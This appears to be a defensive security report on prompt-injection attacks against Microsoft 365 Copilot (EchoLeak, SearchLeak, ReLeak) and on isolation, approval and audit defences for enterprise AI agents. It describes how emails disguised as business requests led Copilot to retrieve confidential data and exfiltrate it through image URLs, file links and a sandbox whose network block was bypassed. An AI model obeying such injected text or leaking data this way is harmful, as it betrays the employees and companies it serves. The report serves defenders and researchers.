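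All three attacks began much as EchoLeak had. An outsider sent an email, Microsoft's XPIA classifier failed to stop it, and Copilot followed the email's instructions when processing it later as part of a normal request. The employee didn't have to open the email, click anything or approve an action. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot rejected direct commands but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Fadilpašić reports that the email presented them as a routine business requirement. Aim had bypassed the classifier with similarly disguised instructions in 2025.

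Copilot then retrieved confidential information that the employee could access. The three attacks differed in how they sent it out.

Copilot put the information into the address of an image, and a Microsoft service passed it on to the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico identify the service as Bing, while Fadilpašić names Teams. Bing seems more likely because two accounts agree on it. Microsoft had already patched earlier attacks that used each service to forward data, Bing in SearchLeak and Teams in EchoLeak. It patched this one, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.

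In one exit route, Copilot created a document containing a web address that included the information, and the document was saved to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background software inspected the file and opened the address. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The request came from Microsoft's servers, so the browser's content security policy did not apply, and it could happen after the employee had finished the chat. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-124132, on 11 November.

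Copilot can write and run Python code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the rest of the network. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but Cato found ways around the restriction and used code to send the information to an outside server without needing a forwarding service. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September and rated its severity 8.6.

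Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The public records for the image and file attacks were still empty when Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them, so outsiders could not compare their severity scores.

Cato knew of no affected customers, but this is weak evidence that nobody used the attacks, because Cato could not see into other companies' systems. Customers would also have had trouble noticing, because in the file and sandbox attacks the data left from Microsoft's own infrastructure and never passed through an employee's browser.

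The three attacks worked independently, so an attacker who found one exit closed could try another. Cato suggested that they could also form part of one larger attack, but did not demonstrate all three together. Extra exits weaken a layered defence because an attacker needs only one open exit. Suppose Copilot has ten possible exits and each has a 90% chance of being secure. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are secure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each new feature that can contact another server lowers that probability.

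### What came back and what was new

The table compares the controls in the three disclosures. "Not involved" means that the attack did not depend on that control.

| Control | EchoLeak, 2025 | SearchLeak, June 2026 | ReLeak, December 2026 | Change since EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming email | Missed instructions addressed to a person | Not involved; a link supplied the request | Missed instructions that looked like business requests | Recurred |
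| Filter on links and images in answers | Missed some notations | Ran after the browser had loaded the image | An image got through; accounts do not explain how | Original gap fixed; other failures followed |
| Content security policy | Bypassed through Teams or SharePoint | Bypassed through Bing | Bypassed through Bing or Teams | Recurred |
| Naming of sources | Copilot left out the email | Not involved | Not reported | Unknown |
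| Limits on what injected text can look up | Attack used data already loaded | Attacker chose the search | Copilot retrieved data for the attacker | Attacks reached more data |
| Checks on addresses in generated files | Not involved | Not involved | Background software opened the address | New |
| Network block on the code sandbox | Not involved | Not involved | Bypassed | New |

The content security policy is the clearest case of a recurring fault. When Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Ravia published the full list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images. It included Bing and the Teams and SharePoint addresses that Aim had used. Anyone reading the report could see that a permitted site was dangerous if it fetched an address supplied by someone else, and a year later Varonis used Bing in this way.

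Checking the list would have taken more work than its two dozen or so entries suggest. A single entry can cover every service under a name such as Bing, and image search normally fetches pictures from other sites. Still, Microsoft was in a much better position than Varonis to find the problem, because it runs Bing and could learn what to look for from an attack on Copilot.

Microsoft's strategy relies on other controls to prevent harm when an injection is not blocked, so the classifier's failure alone is weak evidence against the company's claim. But the controls on outgoing data also failed.

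### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but two facts support it. Forwarding through permitted sites has recurred, and an outsider could again start a leak by sending one email.

Microsoft's response times and defenses also appear to have improved. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. The known dates for ReLeak imply that it fixed the sandbox flaw in 28 to 50 days and the image flaw in 87 to 109 days. Infosecurity Magazine calls this a prompt response. When Rehberger repeated one of his consumer Copilot attacks in 2026, Copilot consistently blocked the document he uploaded. He attributed this to additional safeguards and input filtering, which may stop a known document but not a reworded one.

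The published attacks do not show that attackers now need to combine more faults, as they might if Microsoft's defences had become much stronger. EchoLeak had to get past the classifier, the link filter and the content security policy. SearchLeak also combined three faults, but it needed a click, which is some evidence that a zero-click attack had become harder. ReLeak, however, needed no click, and its sandbox attack, as described in the press, had to get past only the classifier and the network block. These counts are a rough measure of difficulty, because news reports may leave out steps and a short chain can take a long time to find.

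The Next Web overstates the case against Microsoft when it describes EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections from the previous fix. A year passed between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Reprompt attacked consumer Copilot, so it is not evidence that the fix to Microsoft 365 Copilot failed.

Microsoft's claim may hold if it covers only the notations that EchoLeak used, since no later account describes an attack through them. It does not hold more broadly, because permitted Microsoft services kept forwarding data to outsiders. Closing every exit would have been harder still because Microsoft was adding features at the same time. The page preview, Cowork's messages, generated files and the code sandbox each offered a way to get data out that Aim had not used in 2025. Cato's complaint is therefore fair about the forwarding services, but the newer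 exits reflect how quickly Copilot gained features as much as the quality of the earlier repair.

Embrace The Red points to a more general fix. Google and OpenAI check web addresses against a search index before their assistants open them automatically, and Rehberger did not think Copilot used such a check yet. Microsoft could use Bing's existing index. The check would have to examine any outside address contained in a request to Bing or Teams, because the request itself goes to a permitted site. It would also have to cover background software that opens addresses in files. Code running in the sandbox can contact a server without the model opening a page, so the sandbox would still need a working network block.

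## What isolation costs and what it misses: tests in 2026

Microsoft had to close the routes by which data could leave Copilot one at a time because each worked differently. Information-flow control, as in FIDES, would apply the same rule to all of them, but that rule can stop an assistant from doing ordinary work. Suppose the purchasing manager asks her assistant to read a supplier's email and then cancel an old order. Once the assistant has read the email, strict labels may stop it from cancelling the order, even if the email never mentions that order.

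The restriction lasts because further reading can remove permitted readers from a label but never add any. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to check a colleague's personnel record and then send all staff a routine update. The employee has dictated the whole update, but strict labels block it because the assistant has read the record. FIDES's hidden variables avoid this unless the planning model needs to read the record to decide what to do.

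### Reading in a separate branch

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, checks each tool call before it runs. The check takes account of what the tool is about to read, so it can stop a tool that opens a confidential file and emails it in a single step. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the ways forward that the company has allowed in advance:

- complete a missing step, such as recording legal clearance before sending contract terms.
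- get approval for this exact call, which gives no permission for later ones.
- pass the data through an approved program, for example one that removes personal details.
- do the reading in a separate branch of the conversation.

The branch starts as a copy of the conversation, with the same label. It can read an untrusted web page, but it can return only a form with no free text, whose fields APPA fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list. APPA then discards the branch, and the main conversation can keep its old label. A malicious page could still make the branch choose the wrong severity, so the company has to decide whether to trust the answer. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo anything the branch did with tools, such as sending a message.

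Kravchenko and colleagues tested three models in 6,600 episodes, each a single attempt at a task. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, which is based on OWASP's list of risks for AI agents, and 20 office tasks of their own, called Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA fully protected. The protected agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the office tasks, depending on the model and prompt. With permissive rules, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the office tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of their runs ended in a successful attack.

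Most of this usefulness came from APPA's branches and its list of remedies. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the office tasks. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either of these reduced versions.

These results do not show how APPA would perform in a company. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the office tasks to exercise APPA's features and wrote rules to fit those tasks, whereas a company has to write its rules before it knows what employees will ask. Some test prompts encouraged the models to follow instructions in what they read, but nobody revised the attacks to get around APPA. The 1,320 episodes also repeat the same 44 tasks. At 95% confidence, the true attack rate could be as high as about 0.2% if all the episodes are independent, or 6.6% if only the 44 tasks are.

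### Labels that last from Monday to Tuesday

Many assistants keep results from one request to the next, so an attack introduced in one request can take effect in a later one. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an employee who asks an assistant on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the employee asks the assistant to pay it. If the assistant has kept the number but lost the label marking it as outside data, the payment looks like a normal action on the company's own data.

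SPA, their system, stores the label with the data:

1. On Monday, SPA saves the invoice details, their label and a short description of what they are.
2. On Tuesday, the planning model sees the description but not the details, and writes a complete plan.
3. SPA restores the saved label and works out the label of every step. If any tool call breaks a rule, it rejects the whole plan.
4. If the plan passes, SPA carries it out exactly as written.

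SPA would reject the payment if the company requires trusted input for payments. It also treats a step as untrusted if an untrusted value decides whether the step runs. The planning model gets only one try at each request, because repeated attempts could let it adjust an unsafe plan until it passed.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, both as single requests and split into two to five linked requests. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% for single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% for linked ones. SPA rejected about half of the plans, mostly because they passed data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input.

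The benefit was much harder to measure because few attacks succeeded even without label checks. With the checks, the success rate fell from 0.4% to zero for attacks on single requests and from 0.3% to 0.2% for linked requests. Planning before reading probably stopped many attacks, but current models also resist AgentDojo's attacks without added defenses. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests after GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its injections in 160 unprotected office episodes.

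Even when Girrens and Wang turned off label checks and let the planning model see stored data, only 0.6% of attacks on linked requests succeeded. They call their attack a weak test of delayed injection, so these results measure the drawbacks of carrying labels forward much better than they measure the protection it provides.

### Attacking the checks

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that put security checks outside the model, including CaMeL and FIDES. They assessed most of them only on paper and attacked one, Progent. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments a task may use. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them after reading tool results. Progent can run in front of an existing agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to change how the agent works.

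Narisetty and colleagues targeted the model that writes Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get Progent to add it to the permitted actions. They tested eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo workplaces, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and ran the study three times.

| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
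|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held against the adaptive attack, but the strength of its checks was probably only part of the reason. The milder wording meant to persuade the rule writer may also have made the agent less likely to obey the injection. The office results don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the injections there even without protection. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions, which an attacker would need against a design with fixed rules. They also didn't attack CaMeL or FIDES, so the study can't show that those designs resist adaptive attackers.

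A second adaptive test had a similar outcome. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the effects of each tool call with what the user's request authorised. A small automated search for attacks failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority, and the agents' normal task completion fell by at most three percentage points. But the tested version can restore or repair a blocked call without checking the final call again, and the formal guarantee applies to a stricter, untested version. Thirty failures are also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 9.5%, if the targets are independent.

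### What a proof covers

Tests can only try some attacks, whereas a proof can cover every program of a given kind. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved noninterference, which limits how one kind of data can affect another. If two runs differ only in their secret data, anyone who sees only the public results should be unable to tell them apart. Likewise, if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, anyone who sees only the trusted results should be unable to tell them apart.

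Because language models choose their words partly at random, the proof compares probabilities. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities of a visible result *q* in the two runs, and let *d*(*μ*) and *d*(*ν*) be the probabilities that each run stops without a result or never finishes. Then

½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*d*(*μ*) + *d*(*ν*)).

If both runs always finish, the right side is zero and the visible results are equally likely in both. The proof allows a leak when a run might not finish. Suppose a security check blocks a program only if someone's salary is above £50,000. Anyone who can see whether the program finished learns one bit, namely whether the salary is above £50,000.

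Leaking one bit is usually harmless, but an attacker who can repeat the test with a new threshold can halve the possible range each time. Twenty runs can identify one value among about a million. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL allows this. It tracks data within a run, but when a run fails, ordinary code outside the tracked part starts another. Their own agent, Randori, corrects its plan in a rehearsal with invented data, so errors caused by real data never affect the next attempt.

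CaMeL has a second leak that needs no retries. A program can set a public marker and then clear it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the instruction to clear the marker never runs. CaMeL adds a secret label only when an instruction runs, so the marker stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. LLMbda's rules prevent this leak.

Garby and colleagues used Lean, a proof-checking language, to check their proof, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agent. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model that writes the plan, as long as the plan makes no exceptions to the trust rules. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

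### Exceptions and who makes them

Some tasks, such as paying a bill described in an untrusted file, need exceptions. LLMbda has an explicit command, "endorse", that relabels a value as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value cannot make secret data public, but it can let an outsider influence an action.

Randori's planning model decides which values to endorse before it sees them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. The plan endorsed the file's contents, so the payment went through. Without endorsement the attack failed, but Randori could not do the legitimate version of the task either. Nothing in the language stops a planning model from endorsing too much, but the endorsements are at least visible in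 the plan, so a person or program can review them before it runs.

Only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack behind the low attack rate really tested the labels. In the other 97, the attacker needed a tool or file that the user's task would never require, and planning first generally defeats such attacks without labels.

Using GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points. But other designs lost a similar share of their tasks. Garby and colleagues also cite results for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules through the Haskell programming language.

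| Design and AgentDojo tasks | Completed with checks off | Completed with checks on |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| Progent, three workplaces under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In each row, the agent completed 40% to 47% fewer tasks with the checks than without them. The models and tasks differ, but the losses are similar, which suggests that they come mainly from the rules. APPA and Randori lost less usefulness by allowing specific exceptions. Each exception can be safe, but someone has to decide which ones to allow.

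### Leaks through ordinary requests

An outsider may not need an injection if the assistant also answers requests from people other than its user. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of getting private information through apparently normal work. The first was to ask the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page. The second was to give it a list of true and false records and ask it to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. The third was to email the request and have the answer written on a shared page.

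Instructing the assistant to identify the requester and obtain consent did not prevent these leaks. In one version of that defence, 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items leaked, because the assistant often failed to recognise that it was disclosing anything. Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, instead checks every attempt to write or share data. It labels records by owner and blocks protected information from reaching unapproved recipients. With FlowSeal, leakage from the three attacks fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

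FlowSeal's labels don't show whether a message contains any of the private records the assistant has read, so a separate language model checks the message against those records. When the researchers made this checker block every message to an unapproved recipient, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. When they made it allow every message, 24.9% of private items leaked in the shared-page test. Their proof therefore assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. They also excluded prompt injection, so the tests don't show whether an outsider could plant text that misleads the checker.

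With FlowSeal, the assistant often withheld information even when sharing it was right. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under other defences. It often did not ask for consent.

### Harm that the rules allow

An assistant can still give false answers even when its actions are checked. The security company Permiso found that text added to an email could make Copilot include a convincing security alert in its summary. An employee might trust the alert because it appears in Copilot rather than in a stranger's message. Labels could show that a summary drew on outside text, but not whether the summary is accurate.

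Labels also depend on people and software assigning them correctly. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, most designs treat it as the employee's own. Software can also fail to enforce a correct label. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential even though companies had set rules to protect them. Microsoft confirmed the bug, which came to light on 21 January and did not involve an attacker.

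A policy can also have gaps. Kravchenko and colleagues tested FIDES with a policy that did not check what the assistant told the user from its stored memory. With ordinary prompts, FIDES completed all 150 episodes of the memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. When prompts encouraged the models to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks on memory succeeded under the FIDES policy and none under APPA. Much of the difference in both task completion and attack success came from what each policy allowed.

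When no rule can settle a case, designs often leave the decision to the user. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can then target the user's judgement. APPA limits the damage by tying each approval to one exact call, so an attacker can't reuse an approval for another recipient. But if the purchasing manager approves a payment to the wrong account, APPA will still make the payment.

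### From research to products

Microsoft has begun to offer information-flow control to developers. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version labels data as public or private. Microsoft's documentation calls the feature experimental and also lists a label for data that belongs to particular users. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes based on Agent Framework and on GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

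None of these is a finished enterprise assistant, and no vendor appears to have published results from one that enforces such labels in daily use. The closest evidence is the comparison by Kravchenko and colleagues, who tested the FIDES features in Agent Framework on their office tasks. Two configurations completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. But the researchers wrote the policies themselves and left out several restrictions the tasks required, such as exact recipients and the order of certain steps. A company that adopts the toolkit would have to supply those rules.

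## What a company can change: permissions, approvals and records

A company that buys Microsoft 365 Copilot cannot rebuild it around FIDES or repair the link filter and the list of permitted sites that EchoLeak got past. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented that attack. A month later, Microsoft pointed customers to sensitivity labels and data-loss rules, which limit the data Copilot uses. Microsoft's advice is consistent with Ravia's statement, because these settings reduce what an outsider can steal through Copilot but do not stop the outsider from giving it instructions.

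OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides responsibility between the provider and the customer. A provider that runs the assistant usually has to secure the service and keep customers' data separate. The customer decides who may use the assistant, which data it can reach, what it may do and when a person has to approve its actions.

### Labels and data-loss rules

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a company puts on a file or email. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps the contents of items with certain labels out of Copilot's answers, even when the employee is allowed to open them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but could not disclose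 its contents.

Microsoft says Copilot can still list such an item among its sources. Even the name of a file about planned redundancies may be sensitive. Companies can use another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, to hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot.

An attack like EchoLeak, which takes what Copilot has already loaded, can expose at most the loaded items that these settings don't exclude. An attack that runs its own searches can expose at most everything the employee may read, except the excluded items. The attacker's email normally has none of the company's labels, so it still reaches the model and can still make Copilot give false bank details.

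When Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, the DLP rule was in preview and covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview for labelled emails that June, covering only those sent since the start of the year. A company that had joined the first preview and labelled its files could have kept the contents of those files out of the leak, but not its emails. From April 2026, Microsoft extended the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026).

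Labels make Copilot less useful. If the company labels the supplier's contract so that Copilot cannot use it, the purchasing manager can no longer ask Copilot about the contract. The rule has no effect on the contract unless someone labels it.

Microsoft also offers a rule that scans what employees type and blocks requests that contain sensitive data, such as card numbers or secret project names. This can stop an employee from giving Copilot such data, but it is a poor defence against indirect injection, because the attacker sends instructions in an email and can request a secret without including it.

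The company writes these rules, but Microsoft's software has to enforce them. The January 2026 bug affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix almost three weeks after customers reported it. During that time, an injection might have reached emails that a company thought it had excluded. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check. A company can also repeat the invented-project test in each place where it keeps confidential material.

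### Removing access that nobody needs

A company can also make *D* smaller by removing permissions. Microsoft's *Protect your organization's use of AI apps and data* recommends first removing sensitive sites from the assistant's reach, then looking for files that employees have shared too widely. If the purchasing manager can read 40,000 items and 25,000 of them belong to projects she never worked on, removing her access to those leaves 15,000 for an attacker to search.

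Unlike a DLP rule, this also limits what someone could take with her stolen password, because she herself loses access. But the company has to find out who needs each folder, and mistakes will interrupt people's work. The measure does little to protect her mailbox, which may hold the contract negotiations an attacker wants most.

Permissions to act need the same treatment. In an example from OpenAI, an agent processing invoices discovers that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI therefore recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task. An administrator can apply this to agents the company builds, but to a finished product only if the product's vendor provides the controls.

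### Leaving outside email out

Keeping outside email out of the prompt addresses the injection itself. In December 2025, David C recommended that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Strangers aren't allowed to search the company's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it is reading a stranger's email.

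Applying the rule strictly would prevent EchoLeak, but it would also block the purchasing manager's original request, which needs both the supplier's emails and the contract. Reddy and Gujral suggested including outside mail only when an employee asks for it. This would reduce the number of questions an attacker could exploit, but it would not protect the purchasing manager's request.

A list of trusted senders is a less restrictive option. But if a supplier is on the list, anyone who breaks into its mailbox can write to the assistant. A colleague may also forward a stranger's message from a trusted address. The list works better if the software tracks who wrote the text as well as who sent it.

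### How often people approve harmful requests

If the assistant has to read outside mail and use private data, the company can require a person to approve each message before it goes out. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls this the "last line of defense". Approval works only if the person can recognise a harmful request.

Harmful approval requests can be hard to spot, even for a careful reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals that the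 report contains the full rows.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
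| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information around the consequence may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Better requests also take longer to read. An employee with 50 approvals a day would spend about 28 minutes on them if they were all the most informative kind, compared with 14 minutes for the simplest.

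The volunteers probably did better than employees would, because half of what they saw was harmful, while an employee might see thousands of harmless requests before an attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to that situation. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, one ordinary approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

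Anthropic was promoting that automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they knew the projects weren't their own. But Anthropic's figures from real use also suggest that people pay little attention, since users approve 97% of individual requests. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that its coding assistant presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but people seem to look harder at one plan than at a long series of steps.

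Setting permission rules in advance may not stop employees from approving actions they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

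No attacker was involved, and some of the actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved. Excluding that call, the approval rate among people who decided on every action was 32.4%. The two groups also saw different requests, so the second group's higher approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless. The study does show that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. If a company never wants an assistant to send confidential files outside, its administrators should block that action instead of leaving the decision to each employee.

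Frequent requests can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, commercial agents tend to offer review by another AI as the only alternative to constant requests, and users cannot always control that review.

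Fewer, clearer approval requests should therefore help. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception by compromised agents. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check. Hossain and colleagues also used the software behind their approval screen to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%, which suggests that people should review only the actions that software cannot decide on.

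Approval also covers only the actions for which the vendor's software asks, and Copilot did not ask before loading the image in EchoLeak.

### What the records contain

Records let a company find out what an attacker reached and stop the assistant from doing more. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started a task, which agent carried it out, what it did, where any data went, who approved it and what changed. To investigate an injection, the company also needs a record of what the assistant read, because that text contained the attacker's instructions.

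David C suggests that companies may need to keep the model's full input and output. He also expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls could give early warning, unless the attacker has practised on a separate account.

The main audit log for Microsoft's Copilot contains only metadata, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, and investigators need a separate tool, eDiscovery, to read what employees asked. Microsoft says the log shows whether Copilot searched the web. When Copilot reads a file, the log records a Copilot interaction rather than the employee opening the file, so a search for opened files alone would miss it.

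A gap in Copilot's audit log came to light in August 2025. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that someone could get Copilot to use a SharePoint file without the log properly identifying the file. Microsoft fixed this but saw no need to notify customers. Pistachio objected in *Copilot broke your audit log* that companies use these logs to investigate incidents and as evidence in lawsuits. A company investigating a leak from before the fix therefore cannot treat a missing entry as proof that Copilot never read a file.

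Some attacks are hard to reconstruct without the full prompt. TechInformed describes an example from a March 2026 Microsoft guide, in which a finance analyst receives a link to a genuine news site. The attacker has added instructions to a part of the address that the browser does not send to the site, so the site's records would look normal. The AI tool includes the whole address in its prompt and produces a misleading summary.

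Keeping every prompt, however, creates another copy of the company's confidential material that an attacker could steal. OpenAI recommends removing sensitive content where possible and keeping only what investigators need. It also warns that stopping an agent does not cancel credentials the agent has already passed to another service, so the security team has to be able to revoke those credentials as well as stop the agent.

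### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these measures into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input.
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- it can change something or communicate externally.

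An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader because it includes changing something. It would therefore cover the ServiceNow attack that gave an outsider's account the administrator role, even though that attack didn't need to send any data out.

An assistant that reads the purchasing manager's email, searches her files and sends messages has all three properties. The company has three ways to remove one:

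| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the manager would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only emails from trusted senders | Answers that use emails from anyone else |
| Private data | It reads outside emails in a session with no access to her files or other mail | Comparisons with the company's own contracts |
| Outside effects | It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

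Removing outside effects preserves the most useful work, but a customer may not be able to tell whether the vendor has removed them. In 2025, Copilot's answers could make a browser contact an outside server, even though Copilot seemed only to display them. Emailing even a trusted recipient may not be safe, since Copilot Cowork could leak data through an email to the employee's own inbox. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests letting the agent open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, and none it has composed itself.

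The rule applies to a single session, so text the assistant saved from an outside email can bring untrustworthy input into a later one. Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could research on the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. This would prevent a leak, but Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation and that a user may approve a request without reading it.

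### Can anyone remove the risk?

The UK National Cyber Security Centre published David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection because it thought the similar names could mislead developers into expecting the same kind of fix. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on unprotected databases. It became rare after a decade of breaches led to better default settings. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, but without a fix like parameterised queries to end it. He advises companies to distrust products that promise to "stop" prompt injection, and not to use a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

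His advice follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on basic security for AI systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has started an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a summary of public comments on their security. OpenAI cites both in its August 2026 guide.

David C argues that the model will remain easy to confuse, but he still recommends CaMeL and similar designs because isolation limits what the surrounding software lets a confused model do. For example, if an assistant has no way to change a supplier's account number, even a persuasive email can't make it do so.

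A parameterised query protects a database from SQL injection without taking away anything the website needs, but in several tests isolation rules stopped agents from completing nearly half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. A company has to decide which harms are serious enough to justify that loss. It could forbid the purchasing manager's assistant from sending money to an account number taken from an email, and still let it summarise the same email, knowing that the summary might be wrong.
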